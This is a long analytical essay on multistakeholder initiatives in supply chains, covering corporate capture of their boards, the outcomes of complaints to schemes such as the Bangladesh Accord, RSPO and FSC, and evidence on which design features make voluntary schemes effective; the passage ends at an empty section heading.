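Factory owners in Bangladesh now help run the council that inspects their buildings. Multistakeholder initiatives normally share decisions with companies, and this becomes capture only when the companies control the scheme. Board seats are easy to count, but a scheme's decisions on rules that would cost its members money are better evidence of who controls it.

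### Seats and votes

In the 2017 survey by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, civil society groups were the largest bloc on 18 of 43 governing bodies and companies on 16. On 17 of the governing bodies, one group had at least twice as many seats as any other. Companies outnumbered every other group by at least four to one on three boards: those of the palm oil scheme RSPO, the toy-factory program ICTI Care Process, and PEFC, an umbrella body for forest labels. None of the three had a voting rule that offset the imbalance.

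One such rule requires two-thirds of each group to approve a decision. Suppose a board has eight company seats and four for campaign groups. Under a simple majority, the companies can pass anything. Under the two-thirds rule, two campaigners can block a change, but so can three company representatives. The rule therefore protects the existing standard, and companies can keep a weak one without winning a vote.

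The RSPO shows why seat counts can mislead. It adopted strong zero-deforestation criteria a year after the survey listed its board among the most company-heavy. One likely reason is that its company members had different interests. Growers would bear most of the cost of the new criteria, while many brands that bought their oil had already promised to avoid deforestation. An evaluator should therefore count the companies that would pay for a stricter rule separately from those that would benefit from it.

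Civil society seats need the same scrutiny. A university employee may fill one without knowing the industry or anyone who works in it. Amelia Evans, who directs MSI Integrity, says in its *Rethinking MSIs* that most participating groups are large international or capital-city organizations, and that few would claim to represent the affected communities.

### Money, drafting, auditors and exit

A scheme's accounts should show who pays its secretariat, the staff who run it day to day. Suppose five companies pay 60 percent of a $5 million budget in equal shares. Expelling one of them would cost the scheme $600,000 a year, so staff who recommend it may put their own jobs at risk. Reserves or outside grants reduce this pressure. A labeling scheme that charges for each certified product has a similar problem, because it loses income whenever it rejects a company.

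It also helps to check who wrote the first draft of the standard and what changed before the final version. Many schemes began after a scandal, and the companies involved helped write the rules. Tweedie and Giannini, in *Rethinking MSIs*, compare this to inviting foxes to design the chicken coop as well as guard it.

Published documents help with this check, as the secretariat of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) pointed out in response to an earlier MSI Integrity study. It cited its published articles of association and its protocol on civil society participation. But a public consultation doesn't ensure that affected people take part. MSI Integrity interviewed almost 120 workers and residents near member companies in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon, and Evans reports that they knew little or nothing about the schemes meant to protect them.

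Who chooses the auditors also matters, as the Gujarat experiment showed. Forest managers who want an FSC certificate can choose among competing auditing firms, so FSC has to find and exclude the lenient ones.

Finally, an evaluator should ask what a company loses by leaving. MSI Integrity reports that in the worst cases members withdraw when they don't want to address abuses. A company that loses nothing by leaving, perhaps because it can switch to an easier label, can use the threat of leaving to win concessions without a majority on the board, and the minutes may record only that everyone agreed.

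### Telling capture from compromise

Tweedie and Giannini concede that many of their colleagues dispute how far companies have captured these schemes. They reply that industry's power is dangerous partly because it can be subtle and seem reasonable. That may be true, but if reasonable-looking decisions count as signs of capture, it is hard to see what could count against it. An evaluator needs evidence that would look different in a captured scheme than in one that isn't captured.

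| Evidence | Ordinary compromise | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Contested decisions over several years | Each side loses some that matter to it | Companies lose only when the rule costs them little |
| Changes between draft and final text | Companies get more time or flexibility and give something in return | The duty disappears and the other side gains nothing |
| Serious breaches | Large fee-payers face the same penalties as small ones | Cases against large fee-payers stall |
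| Independent proof of harm | The scheme tightens its rules or inspections | The scheme disputes or shelves the findings |

Suppose a draft requires members to pay a living wage within three years. If companies get the deadline extended to five years and agree in return to publish what they pay, the two sides have bargained. If the final text only asks members to "work toward" a living wage, with no date and nothing in exchange, the companies have won outright.

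One defeat like that doesn't prove capture, because the campaigners may have judged correctly that most members would otherwise leave. Capture could explain why only one of eight supply-chain schemes sets a deadline for a living wage, but another possible reason is that many factories could not pay one at the prices brands offer. Drafts, minutes and voting records could help to distinguish between these explanations in a way that the final standards can't.

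### *Not Fit-for-Purpose*

The best-known case against these schemes is a 2020 report by MSI Integrity, which reviewed 40 of them and reached six findings. Over ten years, its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analyzed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and observed schemes' meetings.

| Subject | Finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Schemes became a standard response to abuse, but their credibility is fading | At least 16 of 23 national action plans on business and human rights mention them, but several civil society groups have left |
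| Participation | Schemes entrench corporate power | 13 percent of governing bodies include affected people, and none has a majority of them |
| Standards | Many are weak or narrow | Only two of eight supply-chain schemes explicitly recognize that brands need to buy responsibly |
| Monitoring | Methods for detecting abuse are inadequate | Most schemes require no unannounced audits |
| Remedy | Schemes are not built to provide it | Almost a third have no grievance mechanism |
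| Impact | There is little evidence that schemes protect people | Most of the 20 oldest either claim broad benefits without evidence or publish nothing on the subject |

MSI Integrity concluded that the schemes are suited to learning, experimentation and building trust, and can help create norms. It judged them unfit to protect human rights, hold companies accountable or provide remedy. In its view, they can achieve good results while companies are committed to change, but can do little once that goodwill breaks down.

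It gave two underlying reasons: the schemes work from the top down and leave out the people they are meant to protect, and they have never fundamentally limited corporate power. MSI Integrity therefore wants governments to treat a scheme's existence as a sign that regulation is missing. It also wants workers and communities to be central to the ownership and governance of companies, which goes well beyond reforming voluntary codes.

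### How far the evidence supports the verdict

Most of this evidence concerns design and procedure. MSI Integrity acknowledges that documenting the effects of 40 schemes was "well beyond our capacities", and it relied largely on what the schemes published. It defends this by arguing that a scheme that assures the public about its members must publish enough for outsiders to check those assurances. That is a fair demand, although a scheme that publishes little may still do useful work.

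The verdict combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that governments and buyers should not rely on these schemes to protect people. Evidence about design supports this well, because a scheme without inspections or sanctions cannot dependably stop a member that wants to cheat. Most schemes have also produced little evidence of their effects, despite having had decades to do so.

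The second claim is that the experiment has failed. Proving this requires evidence of what happened to workers and communities, and what would have happened otherwise. MSI Integrity cites reviews that found sparse or mixed benefits, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that every scheme failed.

MSI Integrity calls its main design criteria "necessary, but not sufficient" for a scheme to be effective. It developed them through research and consultation with scheme members, companies and affected communities. A comparison of outcomes under different designs would be stronger evidence that they are necessary. The soy moratorium reduced clearing with no seats for people living in the forest, and the Alliance improved safety committees in Bangladesh without giving unions an enforceable contract. Both cases show that conduct can change under a design that MSI Integrity would fault, though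 neither shows that a scheme can protect the whole range of human rights.

Evidence also suggests that serious harm can occur under a balanced board. The FSC gives economic, social and environmental members equal voting power, but Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance*, found that its certification in Chile contributed to an escalation of violence in the conflict over the Indigenous Mapuche people's claims, leaving all sides worse off. A study of one conflict can't establish how it would have developed without the certificates, but it describes consequences that counting board seats would not reveal.

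### The replies

Bennett Freeman, who had helped to found or govern four of the schemes, answered MSI Integrity in *Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast*, an October 2020 guest essay on the blog of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic deserves some credit for publishing a critic, since it was hardly neutral. It had incubated MSI Integrity, and its students and staff had worked on the report, according to its announcement, *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*.

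Freeman mainly argues that MSI Integrity judged the schemes by a standard their founders never set. He says the founders wanted to supplement governments, not replace them, and expected law to follow when possible. His four schemes also had narrower aims than protecting human rights in general. The Global Network Initiative, for example, deals with how internet companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance.

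This defends the founders well, but it is a weaker defense of schemes whose labels or public claims suggest much more. Freeman also concedes several of the criticisms. He faults the Fair Labor Association for having no trade unions on its board, and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code for oil and mining companies, for not being transparent enough, and he accepts that it is hard to show even a correlation between companies' commitments and outcomes. He and MSI Integrity therefore disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is weak. Freeman would repair the schemes and add laws. Evans replies that outside pressure and more money might bring small improvements, but that three decades is long enough to have spent trying to make the schemes hold companies accountable.

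Another defense is that voluntary schemes create norms that governments later write into law. MSI Integrity partly agrees, since it lists norm creation among the roles that suit such schemes. A plausible example is EITI, which promoted disclosure of what oil and mining companies pay governments. In 2013 the European Union made such disclosure compulsory for large extractive companies based there. But campaigners were already demanding a law before EITI took shape, so it is hard to say how much credit the scheme deserves. A mention in a national action plan is even weaker evidence, because such plans don't bind companies.

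Laws can also adopt a norm in a way that protects companies. Evans pointed to a proposed European law that would have limited the liability of companies that followed recognized industry standards, presumably including those of multistakeholder initiatives. Under such a law, companies that captured a scheme would also gain influence over their own legal duties.

### Two forest labels compete

The American forest industry's trade association responded to the FSC by creating its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). *Competing Environmental Labels* describes a dilemma that the founders of any label face. Few companies can meet a strict standard, but a standard that most companies can meet may be too loose to achieve much. The FSC started nearer the strict end, so a rival could attract companies with a looser standard.

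That lets companies threaten to switch labels. When the FSC moved toward requiring protection for large intact forests, Canadian industry groups objected that they would lose access to wood. The country's largest operators began to promote SFI instead, according to *The World Needs Sustainable Forestry* from NRDC, a campaign group that favors the FSC. Faced with such a threat, the FSC can keep its rule and risk losing forest to the other label, or weaken the rule to keep the forest.

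Competition can also lead the weaker label to raise its standards. In 2005 environmental groups bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that accused SFI of greenwashing. The retailer Home Depot and both labels sponsored Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, which concluded that SFI might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns. A label that wants such a retailer's business has a reason to fix those gaps.

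*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) found that people who disagreed about the direction of change were often measuring different things. It separates a standard's scope (the issues it covers) from how prescriptive it is and what level of performance it demands. For example, two labels might both cover clear-cutting, but one might set a firm limit on the size of the cut while the other only requires managers to consider it. A firm limit could be 40 acres or 400.

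A comparison of the two American labels, the FSC and the SFI, on 48 social and environmental issues found that both became more prescriptive over time, but the FSC did so by more, widening the gap. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's might benefit them. An evaluator who counted new rules would see both labels improving and could easily miss that the SFI, the industry's label, had mostly added cheaper ones.

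The comparison can't show what either label would have required without the other. The FSC might have become even stricter if companies had had no alternative label. In Finland, the FSC and PEFC have become more alike, so competition doesn't always make labels diverge.

The labels' formal governance has also become harder to tell apart. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative's *Comparing SFI and FSC Certification Standards* (2023) says that SFI's board, like that of FSC US, has three chambers for environmental, economic and social interests. A buyer comparing only board structure would have little basis for choosing between the labels.

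Law can limit how far such rivals compete by requiring less. The EU required timber wholesalers to document species and country of origin, so neither the FSC nor PEFC, to which SFI belongs, could keep European customers by not asking for that information. Both committed to tracking systems, Reuters Events reported.

### When civil society members walk out

Campaign groups can leave too, and a scheme loses some credibility when they do. MSI Integrity reports that groups have left over inaction, ineffectiveness and the resources that membership takes, and that their retreat has let corporate interests increasingly dominate the field. A resignation can therefore warn the public about corporate capture but also make it worse, because fewer critics remain among the voting members.

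In 1998 two American unions left President Clinton's Apparel Industry Partnership because they found its agreement too weak on wages and monitoring. The remaining members created the Fair Labor Association without unions. In response, student activists and labor groups helped found the Worker Rights Consortium, an independent investigator with no companies on its board. More than 20 years later, Freeman still counted the absence of unions among the Fair Labor Association's main flaws.

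Greenpeace, an early supporter of the FSC, also left, but other critics thought its departure had not been enough to fix the scheme. As the FSC's general assembly opened in October 2021, these groups published an open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform* (2021), which demanded "immediate structural reform". The letter accused the FSC of failing to protect forests and Indigenous groups, according to Earthsight's *NGOs urge ‘immediate’ reform at ethical wood label to fight global deforestation* (2021).

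A civil society group's resignation is stronger evidence of capture when the group helped build the scheme, names the decisions it objects to, and had tried to change them from inside. It is weaker evidence when the group opposed voluntary codes all along. An evaluator should also find out who took the empty seat. If the board can choose the replacement, companies may be able to swap a critic for a friendlier group without changing the number of civil society seats.

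## Whether people who were harmed get a remedy

A campaign group can resign from a scheme it has given up on, but a village that has lost land to a member company, or a worker fired for joining a union, can only complain. The result depends heavily on whom the complaint is against. Three garment schemes, which hear complaints about their members' supplier factories, reported some remedy in 633 cases. Three schemes in palm oil, timber and sugar, which hear complaints about the members themselves, achieved some remedy in one case.

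*Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Harrison and Wielga, 2023) found 26 international schemes with a grievance mechanism. Twenty published nothing about the complaints they had received, so the study covers the other six: the Bangladesh Accord, the Fair Labor Association, the Fair Wear Foundation, the palm oil roundtable RSPO, the Forest Stewardship Council and the sugar scheme Bonsucro. Harrison and Wielga classified 2,574 human rights complaints by outcome, using the schemes' case records up to 2020 or 2021, and interviewed staff and, where they could find them, the people who had complained. The full database is available through *Pillar 3* (2026), a web page of NomoGaia, the nonprofit that Wielga directs. The 20 schemes left out may do better or worse, but a scheme with good results would have had a reason to publish them.

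### From filing to follow-up

*Unequal access to justice* (Afrizal, Hospes and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of the RSPO's complaint procedure, which is fairly typical. People harmed by a member's plantation fill in an online form. The secretariat decides whether the complaint falls within the scheme's rules, and the company then has 14 days to answer. A panel that includes growers, campaign groups and financial institutions decides whether the company broke the standard. Either side can appeal, and the two can also negotiate directly or use a mediator. If the complaint succeeds, the panel tells the company what to do or stop doing, but it awards no money. Someone then has to check that the company complied.

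Most grievances never become registered complaints. Afrizal and colleagues documented 150 conflicts between communities and palm oil companies in four Indonesian provinces. Sixty-four involved RSPO members, but only 17 of those communities tried to complain to the RSPO, and 11 managed to register a complaint. A major reason was that registering a case was complicated.

The scheme may then reject the complaint as outside its rules. The Accord turned away more than half of its complaints because it can hear only those about health and safety. Bonsucro rejected its only complaint, about the violent removal of communities from their land, because the alleged events took place before the company joined.

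Next, complainants need evidence. In Papua New Guinea, a complaint that a Malaysian palm oil company had taken community land failed because the company produced documents showing it held title. The panel may have been right, but companies can usually afford better records and lawyers than villages. The University of Warwick's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2023), a policy brief from the same research project, therefore recommends that schemes investigate the facts themselves.

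Even a successful complaint can fail to produce a remedy if the company ignores the order and nobody follows up. Some of the Fair Labor Association's case reports end with a plan for correcting the violation, with no record of whether the factory carried it out. Delay is another obstacle. Palm oil complaints took 22 months on average, compared with eight at the Fair Labor Association and seven at Fair Wear.

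### What the complaints achieved

The table gives the outcomes at five of the schemes. The sixth, Bonsucro, had only the complaint that it rejected.

| Outcome | Bangladesh Accord | Fair Wear | Fair Labor Association | RSPO (palm oil) | Forest Stewardship Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scheme's rules | 1,067 | 33 | 22 | 1 | Not reported |
| Settled | 249 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Lost or dropped | 301 | 119 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
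| Won, but the company left or the scheme removed it | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Won, but no remedy followed | 0 | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Won, with some remedy | 410 | 206 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| **All complaints** | **2,027** | **433** | **66** | **39** | **8** |

Harrison and Wielga report that, among complaints the schemes ruled on, the success rates were 58 percent for the Accord, 56 percent for Fair Wear and 41 percent for the Fair Labor Association. Among all complaints, the rates were 20, 48 and 26 percent, which is closer to what a worker should expect when making a complaint.

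The settlements make the palm oil result less certain than it looks. Harrison and Wielga conclude that the RSPO achieved some remedy in only one of nearly 40 cases, but 11 others ended in settlements whose terms are mostly secret. If every settlement gave the complainants something, the RSPO's rate would be 12 in 39, or 31 percent, about the same as the Fair Labor Association's 20 in 66. The researchers rightly warn against assuming this, because a poor community may settle for very little. In one case, the RSPO's panel found child labor and improper wage deductions on an Indonesian plantation, then closed the case after a settlement without reporting what the workers received. The one known remedy is therefore a minimum, and people outside the negotiations can't tell how many of the settlements also provided one.

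The garment figures may be too high. The Accord and Fair Wear keep complainants' names confidential because workers fear reprisals, so the researchers had to rely on those schemes' own reports that a remedy arrived. They could check the Fair Labor Association's cases. Of its 25 successful complaints, eight had produced no remedy. Complainants or other informants confirmed some benefit in 11, and the only evidence for the remaining six is the association's own reports. The Accord's records show no successful complaint without a remedy. Its staff ask complainants whether they received it, but an outsider should interview a random sample in confidence before anyone relies on that result, because the rival Alliance's own records overstated what safety committees had done.

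Case counts also don't measure how many people received a remedy. Fair Wear and the Accord mostly hear from individuals about matters such as unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. Unions bring most complaints to the Fair Labor Association, and one case can cover thousands of workers, so the association's 17 remedies may have reached more people than Fair Wear's 206.

### Golden Veroleum: a ruling without a result

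In October 2012 the campaign group Green Advocates and others complained to the RSPO about Golden Veroleum, a palm oil company in Liberia. The RSPO found that the company had failed to get a community's consent before expanding onto its land. Harrison and Wielga date this finding to 2016. When they collected their data in April 2020, more than seven years after the complaint, the company had done nothing to remedy the violation.

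Other companies escaped complaints by selling the plantation or leaving the RSPO. The Indigenous community of Santa Clara de Uchunya in Peru complained about Plantaciones de Pucallpa in December 2015. The case ended when the company sold the plantation to a firm outside the RSPO, over which the panel had no power. Another case ended in a similar sale, and two more ended when the company quit the RSPO.

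The one palm oil complaint that counts as a success came from another Liberian community, which objected in 2013 when Equatorial Palm Oil planned to expand onto the community's land. The company stopped at the boundary, mapped it jointly with the community and promised in writing not to cross it without consent. The community kept its land, but residents later said that the company was approaching unauthorized people to get around the promise. They also said that it had laid off complainants who worked on the plantation and would not rehire them until it got the land.

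All six successful complaints to the Forest Stewardship Council ended in expulsion. Expulsion protects the label, but an expelled company has no duty to compensate anyone. One expelled company, the timber business Danzer, later changed its practices, made some effort to atone and was able to rejoin. The council told the researchers that it had not designed its system to provide remedies and was working on a reform.

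### JoeAnne Dominicana: six workers rehired

In 2013 the Fair Labor Association received a complaint that JoeAnne Dominicana, a clothing factory in the Dominican Republic, had fired six workers for trying to form a union. An outside investigator reached the same conclusion. The factory accepted a corrective plan, rehired all six and held training sessions to promote acceptance of the union. In 2014 a labor rights organization verified that the factory had done most of what the plan required.

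Less than a year after the first case closed, the union complained again that managers were hostile and looking for ways to push new members out. This time the investigation did not uphold the anti-union claims, though it found that the factory had not followed its own disciplinary rules. The dispute went on for years and drew in the government and the Worker Rights Consortium. An evaluator who visited in 2014 would have recorded a success but might well have changed that verdict a year later.

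This is one reason Harrison and Wielga found it "prohibitively difficult" to judge whether a remedy was effective. They define an effective remedy as one where the violation stops and the person either regains the right in full or receives adequate compensation for the loss. Whether the violation has stopped can change after the case closes. In the 11 Fair Labor Association cases where they could ask, the restoration or compensation usually fell short, typically because it left out pay for the months between dismissal and decision. At the association's average of 8.4 months, a worker who earned $250 a month and got the job back without back pay would have lost $2,100.

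When CSA, a Guatemalan factory, closed, it reportedly paid its workers less than 10 percent of what it owed them. After the Fair Labor Association, its member brands and the Worker Rights Consortium intervened, Gap and Hanesbrands made further payments that brought the total to nearly half of the amount owed. A Guatemalan complainant told the researchers that the association's mechanism was the main reason workers received compensation after a factory closed. This remedy does not meet the two-part definition, although the workers received roughly five times what the factory had paid them.

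A single verdict of "effective" or "ineffective" leaves out too much. It would be more useful to record whether the violation stopped, what share of the loss the complainant recovered, how long it took, and whether there had been reprisals a year later. An evaluator can record all of these without making a philosophical judgment, and can update the entry on reprisals.

### Leverage, and the price of the remedy

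Harrison and Wielga attribute the gap between the garment schemes and the others to leverage. A palm oil grower that loses a case can compare the cost of obeying with the value of membership. Suppose returning disputed land would cost $3 million and certification earns the grower an extra $200,000 a year. The extra income would take 15 years to cover that cost, so the grower would have good reason to leave. A clothing factory faces pressure from the brands that buy from it. If rehiring six workers costs $30,000 a year and a brand's orders bring in $300,000 of profit, the owner will probably rehire them.

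The second remedy is also far cheaper in these invented figures, which points to a weakness in the explanation. The garment schemes heard almost entirely labor complaints and the others mostly land complaints, so the study can't fully separate the effect of leverage from the effect of cost. One case suggests that leverage matters even when no land is at stake. An Indonesian labor rights group complained in 2016 about the palm oil company PT PP London Sumatra and won. The RSPO suspended the company, and there is no record that it tried to return. But this is only one case, and nobody has published what compliance would have cost.

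Governments can give companies more reason to stay in an initiative. Switzerland, for example, applies lower tariffs to RSPO-certified palm oil from Indonesia under a trade agreement. This makes membership more valuable to growers who export there, but it helps complainants only if the RSPO is willing to suspend companies that ignore its orders.

The garment schemes rely on brands' power to make factories comply, but a brand's low prices and short deadlines may have caused the violation. If a factory forces people to work overtime to finish a rush order, a ruling against the factory does not stop the brand from placing another rush order. Fair Wear has a formal procedure for considering whether the brand contributed to the problem, but Harrison and Wielga did not assess how well it works.

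### Why a mechanism can meet the UN criteria and deliver nothing

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set eight "effectiveness criteria" for grievance mechanisms outside the courts. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). The eighth criterion applies specifically to mechanisms that companies run at their own sites.

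| Criterion | What it asks for | What might satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | A conflict-of-interest rule for the panel |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help to use it | An online form and a guide in the local language |
| Predictable | Clear steps, time frames and possible outcomes | A published timetable |
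| Equitable | Complainants can get information and advice | An adviser and a translator |
| Transparent | The parties and the public learn what is happening | A public list of cases |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | A clause that endorses human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | The organization uses complaints to prevent new harm | An annual review |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users help to design it | A consultation before launch |

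Only one of the eight criteria directly concerns outcomes, and it doesn't define an adequate remedy. A United Nations working group acknowledged this gap in 2017. A scheme can do everything in the right-hand column of the table and still have no way to make a grower return land.

The RSPO ranks among the best schemes on the criteria in MSI Integrity's database, and few others match its public record of cases. Researchers used that record to discover how rarely its complaints succeed, though this did not help the complainants. In 2015, the Forest Peoples Programme, a group that supports forest communities, described the RSPO's complaint procedure as a valuable tool for them. Its later study of five complaint procedures, including the RSPO's and the Forest Stewardship Council's, found them far from meeting the UN's norms. The two assessments are compatible, because a procedure can have better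 rules than most others and still work badly.

Nobody checks whether a scheme that claims to follow the criteria actually does. Bonsucro, whose scheme covers 72 million tonnes of sugarcane, says its reformed mechanism follows them, but it pays its outside dispute-resolution body to decide only three complaints a year.

### What a low number of complaints means

On its own, a total of eight complaints against the Forest Stewardship Council's members could mean either that the members rarely harm anyone or that hardly any victims complain.

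Fair Wear, which posts its complaint handlers' phone numbers in factories, received 88 complaints from China. The Fair Labor Association received one, according to the University of Warwick. The association relies mainly on unions to bring cases, and China has no independent unions. Conditions in the two groups of factories may differ, but are unlikely to do so by a factor of 88, so most of the gap probably reflects who was able to complain. Even Fair Wear received almost no complaints from China about the suppression of unions.

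The Accord received by far the most complaints because its staff hand out booklets with the phone number at meetings for all workers. Even so, if it covered about as many people then as its Bangladesh program does now, it received only about one complaint a year for every 7,000 workers.

*Navigating Grievance Mechanisms* (Romis, Brodeur and Aarons, 2026) reports that many company sites receive very few complaints, which managers may take as a good sign. Workers at several sites told Oxfam that they feared reprisals and distrusted a process that management ran. Some avoided the complaint box because it was near a security camera or the personnel office.

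An independent survey can show whether a low number of complaints reflects little harm or little use of the complaint system. Suppose two factories each employ 1,000 people, and last year 40 workers complained about pay in the first and two in the second. A confidential survey then finds that 80 workers in the first factory and 100 in the second had been underpaid. The harm is similar, but half of the affected workers complained in the first factory and only 2 percent in the second. Complaints will probably rise when a scheme starts advertising its hotline, and an evaluator should not count that rise as a failure.

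Satisfaction figures also need careful reading. The University of Warwick reports that 85 percent of the Fair Labor Association complainants interviewed would use the mechanism again, even though some had won nothing. This is evidence that they valued it. But most were union officials, and those in Turkey and India said their courts and labor ministries were unreceptive, so they may have been comparing the mechanism with having nowhere else to take a complaint.

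### New guidance and due diligence laws

Romis and colleagues want companies to connect their workplace and brand complaint channels to one shared by several companies and outside groups, so that a worker could take an unresolved complaint from one channel to the next. One of their examples is Appellando, which German retailers launched in 2024 for fruit and vegetable farms, starting in Spain. If talks with the farm fail, a complaint can move up through five levels to an expert committee, the retailers that buy from the farm and finally a national forum.

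This design gives Appellando the same kind of leverage as the garment schemes, because the farm needs the retailers' orders. But Appellando has barely begun to test the higher levels and does not publish its analysis of complaints. The guidance draws on existing research and on interviews with representatives of about six initiatives, which Oxfam chose partly because they seemed promising. It is a sensible source of design ideas, but it doesn't include the share of each initiative's complaints that ended in a remedy.

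Retailers set up Appellando because of the German Supply Chain Act, which requires companies to provide a complaints procedure or take part in one. The EU's corporate due diligence directive contains a similar duty, although the EU has delayed the directive and narrowed its scope since adopting it in 2024. A company covered by these laws can't escape the duty by quitting a voluntary roundtable. But providing a complaints channel is a much smaller obligation than compensating the people who use it.

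NomoGaia summarizes a study that found the complaint provisions in German and Norwegian law, and in EU and Brazilian drafts, "rudimentary" and unlikely to produce better complaint mechanisms. The study also found from Norwegian companies' reports that many did not understand the basic elements of an effective mechanism. It argues that the law should make companies disclose how accessible their channels are, how they handle complaints and what remedies people received. With this information, a regulator could compile for every company the table of outcomes that Harrison and Wielga could complete for only six of 26 schemes.

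## Which features predict that a scheme will work

A comparison of six complaint procedures couldn't show whether the garment schemes got better results because they had more leverage or because their remedies were cheaper. Reviews of many more schemes suggest that those with strict rules and indirect government involvement tend to get better results, but the reviews are much less clear about which rule matters most.

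### Why comparing schemes is harder than evaluating one

A study of one scheme can compare thousands of plants. Testing whether the power to expel members matters requires comparing schemes that use it with schemes that don't, so each scheme counts as only one case. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (2024) pools 103 studies of only 23 programs. Additional studies of the same program measure its effect more precisely, but they don't add another set of rules to compare.

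Schemes also combine these features, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Five features that a scheme either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, more than the number of programs in that review. If every program with outside auditors also expels cheats, researchers can't determine statistically which feature reduced pollution.

Strict rules can also create a selection effect by attracting only firms that already meet them. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020) warns that self-selection has limited the impact of a wide range of voluntary programs. STAP is the scientific panel that advises the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, and it says the fund's project designers typically ignore the problem.

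### What the reviews found

The early reviews were small and discouraging. Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine studies of American programs and concluded that participants did not improve their environmental performance significantly more than non-participants. A European project examined 12 negotiated agreements in six countries and found mixed results. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 studies of certification for goods and services. Fourteen used credible methods, and six of those found a benefit. Several studies can cover the same scheme, and a small study can easily miss a real effect, so six out of 14 is not a success rate for schemes.

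*Using regulation as a last resort* (RSPB, 2015) is the widest review and the source for the first two results above. The RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, searched the web for voluntary schemes and found enough information to judge 161 of them, in fields from energy efficiency to advertising. It scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether it met its targets, how ambitious those targets were, and what share of relevant firms took part. It then multiplied the three scores, because failure on any one of them limits what a scheme can achieve.

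The charity illustrates the multiplication with an example. Suppose a government wants an industry to cut a pollutant by 20 percent. Half the firms join a scheme with that target, four-fifths of those meet it, and no other firm cuts its emissions. Members' emissions fall by 16 percent, close to the target, but the industry's fall by only 8 percent.

| Question | Share of the 161 schemes assessed | Low scores among those assessed |
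|---|---|---|
| Did the scheme meet its targets? | 91% | 64% |
| Were the targets ambitious? | 30% | 78% |
| Did enough firms take part? | 52% | 57% |
| Any low score at all | 100% | 82% |

The 82 percent is probably too low. The charity could answer all three questions for only 16 percent of the schemes, or about 26, and just one of those avoided a low score.

However, the scoring is harsh. A scheme that attracts half the relevant firms or fewer scores zero for participation and therefore zero overall, even if its members stop polluting altogether. The charity also campaigns for environmental regulation, which could bias it against voluntary schemes, although three academics reviewed a draft. But some of its sources were the industries' own reports, which bias the results in the schemes' favor.

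For most schemes, the charity could not tell what would have happened without them. The review is therefore evidence that voluntary schemes rarely achieve public goals, but it does not show that they have no effect.

The 2024 review examined why programs differ. It rated each program's "governance quality", meaning the rigor of its internal rules, and found that better-governed programs did more for their participants' environmental performance, and that their participants' finances improved too. This fits the earlier disappointing average if many of the older studies covered weakly governed programs. But this is a correlation across 23 programs, and rich, well-run firms may simply prefer rigorous programs.

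### Outside checks and ISO 14001

The best-known test of outside checking concerns ISO 14001, the environmental management standard whose auditors certify a company's procedures rather than its emissions.

*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* followed thousands of American manufacturing plants. Companies that adopted the standard already had better environmental performance than others, and adoption led to further improvement. Earlier evaluations of programs without outside verification had not found this pattern, which suggests that verification may explain the difference.

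Responsible Care does not fit that view well. Its switch to outside certification on the same model brought no detectable change in emissions or accidents. One plausible reason is that companies had volunteered for ISO 14001, whereas chemical companies had to accept certification to remain members of Responsible Care. An audit of procedures may mainly help managers who already want to cut pollution.

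The Gujarat experiment gives firmer support for independent checks, because the plants that got them were chosen at random. But it combined direct measurements of pollution, auditors paid from a central fund and a regulator that could act, and few schemes have all three. Participants at a United Nations expert meeting noted that auditing firms often have more money and influence than the schemes they audit for (Batistic, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025, *The changing landscape of sustainability governance. What next for VSS*). Competition among those firms can also lower the quality of certification.

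Members of a scheme have reason to resist paying for stricter inspections. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats voluntary programs as clubs whose members share a reputation. Each member benefits when the others are inspected strictly, but saves money if its own inspection is lax.

### When expulsion is a penalty

The threat of expulsion should discourage heavy polluters from joining for the reputation and members from reducing their efforts once they have it. Lenox calls the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. The threat works only if an expelled company loses something it values.

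Because of that condition, the number of expulsions is a poor measure of strictness. The Global Compact excluded far more companies than the Alliance in Bangladesh suspended factories. But a factory suspended by the Alliance lost all the member brands' orders at once, while a company excluded from the Compact lost little more than the right to call itself a member.

Trade associations are poorly placed to expel members. Nash explains in a volume from the US National Academies that an association that regulates its members risks driving them away, and firms outside it still enjoy many of the benefits, such as its lobbying. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. These associations need their codes to look strict, but they also need their largest fee-payers to stay.

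A severe penalty does not have to be imposed often to work. If a scheme has never expelled a member, the threat of expulsion may have kept everyone compliant, or the scheme may never have looked for violations. Independent measurements of members' conduct can distinguish the two. Researchers used such measurements to show that Responsible Care's lack of expulsions did not reflect falling pollution.

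### Disclosure needs someone who can act on it

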